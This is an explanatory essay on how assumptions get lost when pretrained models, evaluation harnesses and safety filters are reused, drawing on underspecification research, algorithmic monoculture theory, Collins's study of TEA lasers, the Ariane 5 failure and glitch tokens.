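# Reusing pretrained models, evaluation harnesses and safety filters: which assumptions are lost in transfer

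## What is reused, and what a tacit assumption is

Reuse in machine learning means building an AI system from parts that another party has already trained, tuned and tested. Training a large neural network from scratch costs more than most organisations can pay, so they adapt an existing model to their purpose, measure it with someone else's test software, and add a ready-made filter to catch harmful content. Programmers have built on other people's code libraries in much the same way for decades. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by the source of their behaviour. Human-written instructions determine what a library does, while a trained model's behaviour comes from parameters that an optimisation process fitted to data. Nobody can find the limits of that behaviour by reading the code. The people who trained the model knew some of the limits,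 guessed at others and wrote down part of what they knew.

### Components and the ways to reuse them

A component is a ready-made part that someone uses in a new system. Most of the evidence on lost assumptions concerns pretrained models, evaluation harnesses and safety filters.

A pretrained model is a model that one party trains on a large body of data and others then use, either as it is or after further training. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a prominent example. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing such models, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were more than 300,000. The two counts presumably include different things, and neither shows how many systems are in service.

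An evaluation harness is the software and environment that give a model its test tasks, run it and score the results. A well-known example is the research group EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, which turns questions from published tests into prompts, passes them to a model and computes a score from the answers. *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) describes a "common task framework" in which developers compete for the best result on one fixed dataset. Its example is GLUE, a set of language tests with a public ranking. Harnesses are important to this way of measuring progress because a ranking is meaningful only if everyone runs the tests in the same way.

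A safety filter is a classifier, probe or word list that flags or blocks content judged harmful (a probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text). Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection*, for example, sorts pictures into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work). It was the most downloaded of the 1.86 million Hugging Face models that Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg examined in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). It is also a fine-tuned image model, so a safety filter can itself be a reused pretrained model and can inherit assumptions from its base model.

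Developers reuse a pretrained model in several ways, and each changes something different. In the lightest, the downstream user sends text or images to the producer's servers through an interface and gets an answer back. The producer keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and can replace them.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a new purpose. In the version Varshney and colleagues describe, the developer freezes the early layers of the network, which pick up general features of the data, and retrains only the last few on the new task. A common variant keeps all the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

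Quantization compresses a model to lower numerical precision, which makes it smaller and cheaper to run. In a simple 8-bit scheme, the developer finds the largest absolute value in a block of weights and divides it by 127 to get a step size *s*. The developer then stores each weight *w* as the whole number nearest to *w*/*s*, and the running model multiplies that number by *s*. If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005, and a weight of 0.0123 comes back as 0.010. If the block also contains an outlier of 6.35, the step grows to 0.05, and the same weight comes back as zero. The error therefore depends on the other weights in the block, and testing only the full-precision model does not measure its effect.

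Merging combines the weights of two models, usually descendants of the same base model. The simplest form is a weighted average, *a* times the first model's weights plus (1 − *a*) times the second's. Merging this way involves no training, and the merged model may never have been given the tests that either parent passed.

Finally, a developer can use one model to train another. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". DistilBERT, a smaller model distilled from Google's language model BERT, accounts for about 1.1% of all-time Hugging Face downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). A student can learn from outputs alone, so the two models need not share any weights.

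These operations can be applied one after another. Laufer and colleagues trace the family of IBM's granite-3.1, a language model with 146 recorded derivatives. The base model has eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized, and the family tree spans five generations. Someone who uses a model from the last generation depends on choices made by several strangers.

### Tacit assumptions

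A tacit assumption is a condition that a component's tested behaviour depends on but that is not stated where the next user would look for it. The condition may appear in a paper's appendix or be remembered by an engineer and still be tacit for the person who downloads the file. Tacit knowledge is different. It is know-how that people use without having written it down, and sometimes without being able to. An engineer with the right tacit knowledge may satisfy a tacit assumption every day without noticing it.

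It helps to sort these conditions by what they are about. The examples below are illustrations, not reported incidents.

- Inputs: a filter that learned from photographs receives drawings.
- Format around the model: a chat model whose makers tuned it on messages with special markers at the start of each turn gets plain text without them.
- Settings: a team copies a threshold, the score at or above which a filter flags an item, from a system with quite different traffic.
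- Purpose: a site uses a filter that was good enough to queue pictures for a human moderator to close accounts automatically, where each false alarm costs much more.
- Environment: an evaluation harness stops every task after ten minutes, which was ample on its makers' hardware and is too short on a slower machine.

Assumptions about inputs are often the hardest to recover, because they are implicit in the training data and producers publish less and less about that data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

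Format includes more than prompt templates, whose effect researchers have since measured. Yasmin and colleagues list the vocabulary file and configuration settings, along with the architecture and weights, among the things a developer needs to use a model correctly. The vocabulary belongs to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. A model paired with another model's tokenizer still runs, but the numbers it receives stand for different words.

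A wrong setting can be just as hard to notice. Falconsai's filter, for example, produces two raw numbers for each picture, *a* for "normal" and *b* for "nsfw". Softmax, a common function, turns the pair into shares that add up to one, so the "nsfw" score is 1/(1 + e^(*a* − *b*)). Sigmoid, another common function, treats each number separately, so the score is 1/(1 + e^(−*b*)). If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, softmax gives 0.27 and sigmoid gives 0.73. With the same weights and the same picture, a site with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore keep the picture if it used softmax and block it if it used sigmoid.

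Microsoft's Azure catalogue offers the same filter as *falconsai-nsfw-image-detection*. The caller can choose sigmoid, softmax or neither, and the sample request uses sigmoid. Falconsai's own sample code doesn't specify a function, so Hugging Face's library applies softmax, its default for a model with two classes. Two developers who each copy a different example will therefore get different scores for the same image. On the discussion page for Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection*, one user asked how to get the scores that the demo showed, and another opened a thread on false positives. This mismatch could prompt such questions, though neither thread proves that it did. A threshold can also become unsuitable when the producer updates the model, even if the user changes nothing.

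*Politics of data reuse in machine learning systems*, by Thylstrup, Hansen and colleagues, notes that researchers have defined data reuse in two ways: as use for a new problem, and as use by someone other than the originator. The same distinction applies to models. A company can lose an assumption by using its own filter for a new purpose, while an outsider can use that filter for its original purpose and lose nothing. The paper also makes a more radical claim, that data, algorithms and their surroundings are so entangled that no clean boundary between them exists. If so, no list of a component's assumptions could be complete. That seems right, though an incomplete list could still help catch the serious mistakes.

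### How people come to trust a component

People seldom re-examine a part that works. Latour (1987), in *Science in Action*, uses a scene from the Institut Pasteur in Paris to explain how this happens. In 1985 a visiting computer scientist, John Whittaker, brings up a picture of the DNA double helix on his Eclipse MV/8000 computer. In 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick could not yet tell whether the molecule had two strands or three, and in 1980 the engineers building the computer could not keep it running for more than a few seconds. Whittaker can use both the helix and the computer without trouble and without knowing this history. Both have become what engineers call black boxes, and in Latour's words "only their input and output count".

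Latour does not treat this as negligence, because Whittaker takes little risk in relying on the helix and would get nothing done if he had to establish its shape again first. But in another episode from the same chapter, reuse leads to a mistake. While still looking for the structure of DNA, Watson copied the chemical forms of its bases out of textbooks, found that each base paired neatly with its own kind, and wrote to his boss in triumph. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer, told him that the textbooks were wrong and that chemists had for years preferred those forms on very little evidence. Watson had reused a component with a bad assumption inside it, and the agreement among the textbooks had made it look safe. He found out because he happened to share an office with Donohue. The sociologist Harry Collins observed a similar dependence on personal contact among scientists who built lasers.

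Someone who downloads a model usually gets no personal instruction from its makers. This is close to the centre of the argument that Varshney and colleagues made in 2019. A pretrained model passes from one user to the next bit for bit, because changing it from the ground up would mean paying for the training again, which pretraining is meant to avoid. Yet users can reinterpret what they receive. The paper compares the model to the Ford Model T, which Ford built as a passenger car and American farmers used as an engine for washing machines, butter churns and wood saws. Within a year of BERT's release, other people had adapted it to clinical medicine, scientific papers and patents. Most of them got the file anonymously from a public repository, without instruction, so little of its context came with it. The PatentBERT paper, for instance, reports BERT's size and says that as little of the code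 as possible was changed, but does not discuss the data behind BERT.

Varshney and colleagues doubted that documentation would close the gap. Model cards, the short descriptions that producers can attach to a model, were then a recent proposal. They objected that a card describes the model as released and has no expiry date. It does not cover how fine-tuning affects performance or safety, although fine-tuning is a main reason to reuse a model. Cards have since become common (Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models), which answers the complaint that hardly anyone used them but not the objection about fine-tuning.

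The bit-for-bit claim holds when a user copies a file directly from its producer, but many users now get their copy from an intermediary who has converted or compressed it. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other people's models, had the largest share of downloads of any developer, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, came second with 9.6%. So the numbers in the file may have changed as well as the use, and a downstream user who sees a familiar model name may not realise it. The 2019 paper also relies on examples, which make the loss of context plausible but do not measure how often it causes damage.

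### What can happen to an assumption, and how anyone could tell

When a component moves to a new system, a tacit assumption can be lost, kept knowingly, or kept unknowingly. It is lost if the condition no longer holds in the new system. The component may still work, by luck or because the condition mattered less than its makers believed, but the original tests no longer give a reason to expect that. The assumption is kept knowingly if the condition still holds and the downstream user has read about it or tested for it. It is kept unknowingly if the condition still holds but nobody is aware of it. For example, Yasmin and colleagues print three lines of code that load a multilingual version of BERT. The developer types the same model name twice, once for the tokenizer and once for the weights, which loads the right vocabulary. The developer may never learn that the pairing mattered, and would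 then have no reason to protect it when somebody later rewrites those lines.

The conditions under which a model works can differ from those written in its documentation. The Hugging Face user perrytheplatypus published *falconsai-finetuned-nsfw-detect*, a fine-tuned copy of Falconsai's filter. Its card reports 1.0 for precision, recall and accuracy but does not describe the images that produced those scores. The copy may suit the same pictures as the original or quite different ones, and a person choosing it cannot tell which from the card.

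Unwanted properties can also transfer unnoticed. Varshney and colleagues argue that social biases in a base model pass into its descendants because users treat the model as a box of general intelligence and do not ask what is inside. Traces of ancestry do persist in the weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tests a method for working out from weights alone which of two related models is the parent. The method identified the parent in all 37 parent–child pairs even after every model in three families had been compressed to 8 bits and expanded again, when it could use all the available comparison models. This result concerns the weights and does not establish that any particular behaviour, or the conditions for it, also transferred.

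Telling the three outcomes apart requires different kinds of evidence. A theoretical argument can identify how an assumption could be lost, and sometimes prove that no test of the part alone would reveal the loss, but it can't establish how often this happens in practice. A case report establishes that a loss occurred and may reconstruct how, but even many case reports can't establish a failure rate, because people rarely write up reuse that went smoothly. Interviews and surveys can uncover conditions that were never written down, but only those that people can articulate and are willing to admit. They rarely reveal assumptions that were kept without anyone knowing.

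Repository records cover millions of models and show what people declared, copied and left out, but an empty field in a model card may reflect ignorance, haste or a private document kept elsewhere. Establishing cause and effect requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers change one condition, such as the template or the numerical precision, hold the rest fixed and measure the difference. Strictly, the result applies only to the models and tasks tested, and researchers can only vary conditions that somebody has already thought of. Tests of remedies compare users or systems with and without an aid such as better documentation or a fresh round of testing in the new setting. These tests can show whether writing an assumption down changes what the next person does, which is a harder standard to meet than whether that person could have read it.

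## Theoretical arguments about reuse and reliability

Several arguments from the sociology of science, statistics and game theory suggest that a part becomes less reliable when someone reuses it, but one good argument from open-source programming suggests that reuse makes it more reliable.

### Knowledge that stays with its makers

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories involved in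 the transfer.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. He heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

Some of this was secrecy. A member of the originating laboratory told Collins that its articles included enough detail to prove the laser worked but never enough for anyone else to build one. But openness would not have solved the problem, because the makers did not know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance (opposition to changes in current), which people then thought insignificant. A scientist from the originating laboratory recognised this only because of his previous experience.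 In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins described a similar problem. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

The instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations could not do the machining. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

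People who tune models and filters may be in the same position. Suppose a team tries forty combinations of settings and keeps the one that works. The team may not know whether the learning rate, the order of the data or the way it resized the images made the difference. Its documentation could then give a threshold to three decimal places when any nearby number would do, and omit the resizing step that the result depends on. Longer documentation might not help, since nobody would think to mention resizing. The failed attempts to learn from middlemen are also a bad sign for users who get a model from a repackager that never trained it. In a later book, which Taber (2013) reviewed, Collins argued that communities, rather than individuals, hold an important part of tacit knowledge. If he is right, hiring one of the producer's engineers would transfer only part of what the producer's team knows.

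Collins thought his laser builders were an unusually suitable case for his argument, not a typical one, because the field was new and the scientists had learned little of the relevant craft during their training. He also accepted that someone might in principle build a working laser from published sources. His *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) describes a second case, in which Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly vibrations in the crystal die away. Western laboratories repeated the measurements only some twenty years later, and Collins attributed at least part of that delay to tacit knowledge.

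A serious objection to applying Collins's study of lasers to models is that a model is a file, not a physical object. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. With model weights, a checksum (a short number computed from the whole file) shows almost at once whether two copies match. Copying the file copies everything in it, including details whose importance nobody has noticed, so a downstream user can run Qwen without knowing how to train it.

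Even an exact copy of a component, such as a filter, can be wrong for a new site because, as with BERT, little of the context comes with the file. The laser builders knew when they had failed because there was no beam, but a filter in the wrong setting still returns scores, so its failure is harder to notice.

### What a test score leaves open

These differences in surroundings matter more because a good test score does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that the developers kept out of training. Which model it produces depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number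 that determines things like the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

Their simplest example is an epidemic model whose two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so the case counts determine only that difference. For illustration, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 5%.

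A classifier's test set can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose drawings make up 0.1% of the pictures used to test a safety filter. Two versions of the filter agree on every photograph, but one gets all the drawings right and the other gets them all wrong. Their accuracy differs by 0.1 percentage points on the test set, but by 20 points on a website where a fifth of the pictures are drawings.

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether real pipelines have this problem by training the same model repeatedly, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the seed. After checking that the held-out scores were nearly equal, they ran stress tests, which probe a model with specially chosen or altered inputs. In one experiment they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard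 deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The lower average shows that pixelated pictures are hard for all fifty models, while the wider spread reflects underspecification. A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

Underspecification differs from the case in which every model learns the same wrong pattern from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so any model that used all the available information would have relied on them. In an underspecified pipeline, a model with the right behaviour may score just as well as the others, but nothing in the pipeline favours it.

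Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can also perform alike on a standard test but differ on others. The researchers fine-tuned one large image model thirty times from the same saved weights. Accuracy averaged 86.2% on ordinary pictures, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on pictures with altered contrast. They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version twenty times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and actual employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so the behavior of a fine-tuned BERT depends partly on chance in pretraining, which the downstream user doesn't control.

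Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser six times from byte-identical weights, changing only the seed. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the collection used for training, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, another collection, they differed by as much as 8.57 points, and the run that did best on LibriSpeech did worst. A larger and more varied training set weakened the seed's effect on the gaps between demographic groups but did not remove it.

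Other work suggests that training is often more stable than this. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of small language models and found that training was highly consistent across random seeds, apart from some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differed between models trained with different seeds. The predictions diverged partway through training, and only the larger models later moved back towards agreement. Models that generally agree could still differ greatly on a well-chosen stress test, but their agreement makes it less likely that the behaviour of every reused model depends largely on chance.

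The argument also has limits. A user who uses one released file unchanged has no seeds left to vary, and can measure that file's behaviour in the new setting. D'Amour and colleagues treat a held-out score as a kind of contract about data like the training data. Underspecification means that the score doesn't determine how the model will behave on other data, not that the model will behave badly.

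### Failures in common

Products that share a component can fail together. Suppose three products each have a filter that misses 5% of harmful items, and someone sends the same harmful item to all three. The chance that all three miss it is one in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) if the filters fail independently, but one in 20 if the products share one filter.

Real filters might fall between these extremes. Suppose a fifth of each filter's misses have a common cause, perhaps because all three makers trained their filters on photographs and some of the harmful items are drawings. All three filters then miss the same 1% of items for that reason. Their remaining misses coincide about once in 15,000 items, so almost all the joint failures come from the common cause.

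| How the filters fail | All three miss the item | At least one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 8,000 | 14.3% |
| A fifth of misses from a common cause | about 1 in 100 | 12.5% |
| Together, as one shared filter | 1 in 20 | 5% |

Suppose three safety filters each miss 5% of the items they should catch. If they failed independently, all three would miss one item in 8,000. If even 1% of each filter's misses had a common cause, all three would miss about one in 1,600, five times as many, and a fourth filter with the same weakness would barely help. Buying filters from three suppliers therefore gives less protection than it seems to if the suppliers started from the same base model, though how much real models' errors overlap has to be measured.

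The average number of misses is the same in all three rows, but sharing a filter concentrates the misses on fewer pictures. This is better if publication on one site is enough to do the damage, because fewer harmful pictures get published anywhere. It is much worse if the filters are successive layers of protection. It is also worse for someone whose harmless picture is blocked, since the other sites will block it too.

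Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can also reduce the average quality of decisions. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. A firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either human evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, with the same mistakes.

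Kleinberg and Raghavan considered two firms that each hire using either the same algorithm or human evaluators. They proved that, under two conditions, there is always some accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, but the two firms together would hire better people if both used humans. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The second condition is that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

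The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the humans. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm prefers its own evaluator, because when it chooses second, an independent evaluation is better than taking the algorithm's second-ranked candidate. Suppose the algorithm then improves until the firm is indifferent between the two. Let *F* be the expected value of a hire for a firm that chooses first with a human evaluator. Let *S*ₐ be the value for a firm that chooses second with a human after a rival that used the algorithm, and *S*ₕ the value after a rival that used a human. Because the firm is indifferent, the total value when both firms use the algorithm is *F* + *S*ₐ. The total when both use humans is *F* + *S*ₕ, which is larger by the second condition. If the algorithm improves very slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but the total is still lower than with two humans.

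The loss from sharing a ranking can be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in an example with three candidates. In another example, with three firms, each firm's average fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. The result also depends on the kind of error in the rankings. Sharing does no harm under one standard ranking model, and under another, with fifteen candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

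*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that when each firm chooses its source of advice selfishly, the total value of the hires is at least half of the best the firms could achieve through their choice of advice. This holds for any number of firms, provided that no candidate has negative value and that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The paper concludes that monoculture is "not that bad", but losing half the value, even as a worst case, is still a large loss. The guarantee also weakens when the advice is systematically wrong, which a lost assumption might cause.

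It is unclear how much of this applies to safety filters. The hiring theorem matters mainly where users of a component compete for something scarce, as firms do when they want to hire the same person. Websites don't compete in this way when they block the same picture. The risk of excluding the same people everywhere applies more directly to filters. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues with evidence that systems with shared pretrained components systematically exclude the same individuals. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical analysis, questions whether monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion.

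The effect of sharing a component on reliability depends heavily on whether it is better than the separate ones would have been. In the filter example, three separate filters with a fifth of their misses in common all miss the same items about 1% of the time. If the three companies together built one filter that missed only 1% of items, they would have no more joint failures than before and far fewer misses overall.

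### Many users and the search for defects

Sharing a component could improve it because more people can look for its faults. The programmer Eric Raymond summed up this idea, which he called Linus's law, as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) quotes his fuller version, which covers people who test software by using it as well as people who work on its code. Testing by use matters for models because their defects show up only when someone runs them.

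Suppose a defect appears in a share *p* of uses, and a user who meets it reports it with probability *r*. If uses are independent, the chance that someone has reported it after *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*. If the defect appears once in 1,000 uses and one affected user in 100 reports it, the chance of a report is 1% after 1,000 uses, 63% after 100,000 and more than 99.99% after a million. A company that used a private component 1,000 times and noticed every failure would also have a 63% chance of finding an equally rare defect, so a large number of users can make up for a low reporting rate.

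Exact copying strengthens this argument because a fault in a released model is present in every unchanged copy, so one good report can help all its users. A fault in one laboratory's laser, by contrast, might have been peculiar to that laser. Fine-tuning weakens the argument, since models fine-tuned from the same file can behave differently.

The blog post *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* (2015) argues that people find a bug only when they run into a problem and are annoyed enough to look for its cause. Some defects annoy almost nobody, even when they are widespread. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, affected about 18% of secure websites, according to Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. Schryen, in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, cites a study of the open-source operating system OpenBSD in which vulnerabilities present from the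 start survived for a median of at least 2.6 years.

User reports about safety filters are probably lopsided for a similar reason. Users have reason to complain when a filter blocks a harmless photograph, but those who get a harmful picture past it have reason to keep quiet. Even a large number of users may therefore expose many false positives but few misses. A producer who responded only to complaints might raise the blocking threshold and let more harmful pictures through.

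Popularity helps even less with a defect that appears only in the new user's setting. For everyone else *p* is zero, so the chance of an earlier report is zero however large *n* is. The disputed software failure on the Ariane 5 rocket was of this kind, since the software had worked on Ariane 4. In less extreme cases, only the uses that resemble the new one count. If one in 10,000 of a million earlier uses was similar, only a hundred count, and the chance that someone has reported the defect in the example above falls to 0.1%.

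The new user can do much better with a small test. If the defect affects 2% of the pictures on her site, a random sample of 200 will include at least one affected picture about 98% of the time. She still has to recognise it, which may require knowledge the makers never wrote down.

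## Case reports of assumptions lost in reuse

The board that investigated the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket found that a test under the new flight conditions would have exposed the fault that destroyed it. The case is now the standard warning about reused software, though people often retell it with details that the report does not support.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures which way the rocket points and how it moves. The system and its software were practically the same as on Ariane 4.

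One part of the software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement more than ten years old. On earlier Arianes, a late hold in the countdown could have forced the crew to repeat an alignment that took 45 minutes or more, so the designers let the function run until ground equipment could take back control. This helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked.

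The alignment function calculated a horizontal bias that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software then converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias became too large to convert, and the software raised an error.

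The specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. The designers were thinking of random hardware faults, for which a backup unit is a sensible safeguard. But the backup ran identical software and had stopped for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic output from the failed unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

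The lost assumption was that the horizontal bias would stay within the 16-bit range for as long as the function ran. Engineers had looked for conversions that could fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several contractual levels made this decision together, so quite a few people knew about the assumption.

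It is less clear where anyone wrote the assumption down. The board found no justification for the decision in the source code itself, and said that the amount of documentation had "essentially obscured" the assumption from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. It did not name a document in which an Ariane 5 engineer could have looked up the limit. It also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The belief in a safety margin was correct for Ariane 4, but apparently nobody had calculated the conditions under which the margin would run out.

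The project lost the assumption when the partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. As a result, the supplier tested the unit rigorously against its specification without ever simulating Ariane 5's flight. The board thought a ground test would have exposed the problem if the supplier had put the unit on a turntable and fed it artificial acceleration signals for the predicted flight.

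The project could also have caught the fault in its simulations of the whole rocket. It had planned to include the real inertial units but decided in 1992 to use software models instead, partly because the test signals could not match the units' precision and partly because the units would already have passed their own tests. The board accepted the technical arguments but saw a definite risk in treating earlier use on Ariane 4 as validation. After the accident, investigators ran the inertial software with the actual Ariane 5 trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

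### The dispute over contracts

For Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, the loss was a "reuse specification error". They wanted every reusable module to carry a contract, an explicit statement of what it requires and what it guarantees. A contract in their sense has three parts. A precondition must hold before anyone uses the module, a postcondition holds afterwards if the module has done its job, and an invariant holds throughout. The missing precondition on Ariane was roughly

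−32,768 ≤ horizontal bias ≤ 32,767.

In Eiffel, a language Meyer designed, programmers write such conditions into the code. Tools can extract them as documentation, and the program can check them while it runs. Jézéquel and Meyer thought this would probably have prevented the crash, and they called reuse without a contract "sheer folly."

Their own account shows how easily a limit can change as people pass it on. They describe a conversion from a 64-bit integer to an *unsigned* 16-bit integer, which would put the limit at 65,535. An engineer who copied that figure into a contract would have approved a value of 40,000, which the real software could not convert. The limit, according to them, was in an obscure part of a document, which is more definite than anything in the board's report.

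The article started a long argument in internet newsgroups, and Jézéquel later published extracts from it. Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the programming language used for the Ariane software, agreed that a component should state its requirements. But he found the case for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing" because almost any additional care at that point in the code would have prevented the crash.

Ken Garlington, whose critique appears in the same collection as Dewar's post, argued that contracts would have been neither necessary nor sufficient to save the rocket. He also worried that writing and analysing conditions would take time from other safety work that may be more valuable. Contracts can also make software more complex, and simpler software tends to be safer. If engineers switch the checks on for testing and off for flight, the timing changes, and tests can miss faults that depend on timing.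 The compiled program also changes, and Garlington had documented Ada compilers that produced correct code with checks on and incorrect code with them off. Engineers could test both versions completely, but he thought completely testing even one was hard enough.

Jézéquel replied that the article had never claimed so much. He wrote that contracts are, strictly speaking, neither sufficient nor necessary, but that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. An engineer can do that by reading the conditions without running them, which resolves the objection about timing. But Garlington also asked what a contract that nobody runs offers that an ordinary comment does not. Ted Velkoff, a programmer who had written his conditions as comments in a system of about 8,000 lines, answered that he had needed to keep the comments consistent with the code by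 hand. He conjectured that most members of a large team would not bother. Robert White, an embedded-systems engineer, said that the aerospace industry had required written specifications, and tests against them, long before Eiffel existed. He thought the Ariane project had failed to follow its own industry's practice.

Jézéquel's modest version of the claim is hard to dispute. The board said that a declaration of limitations should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that such a declaration would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Meyer continued to defend the stronger claim that systematic use of contracts would probably have prevented the crash, though he accepted that nobody could prove it.

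The stronger claim is doubtful because the horizontal bias was internal to the unit. Someone planning an Ariane 5 flight knew the trajectory but not the bias, and would have had to calculate the bias from the trajectory to check the precondition. The partners had agreed to leave out the data needed for that calculation. An automatic check would not have helped during testing, because no test supplied Ariane 5 values. The software did detect the error in flight, but the prescribed response led to the loss of the rocket.

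This comparison is even harder for AI components. A safety filter's precondition might be that new pictures resemble those in its training set, and nobody can verify that by checking whether a number falls within a range.

### Tokens without training

A language model's vocabulary can carry an assumption about text the model has never seen. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported in the post *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that OpenAI's GPT-3 models, when asked to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", could answer with an unrelated word, such as "distribute". The string was the username of a prolific contributor to a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. It had its own token in the vocabulary that OpenAI built for GPT-2 and reused for GPT-3.

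Developers usually build a model's vocabulary from a sample of text before training it. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. A username that appears often enough in the sample can therefore get its own token. If the developers then train the model on other text, or clean the text differently, the model may almost never see that token.

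The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. When the input and output embeddings are separate, training adjusts a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in the training text. If it never occurs, the embedding keeps its random starting values, apart from weight decay, and the rest of the network never learns to use it. Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With a learning rate η and a decay setting λ, it multiplies an unused embedding by 1 − ηλ per step. For example, with η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of the embedding's original length remains after 100,000 steps.

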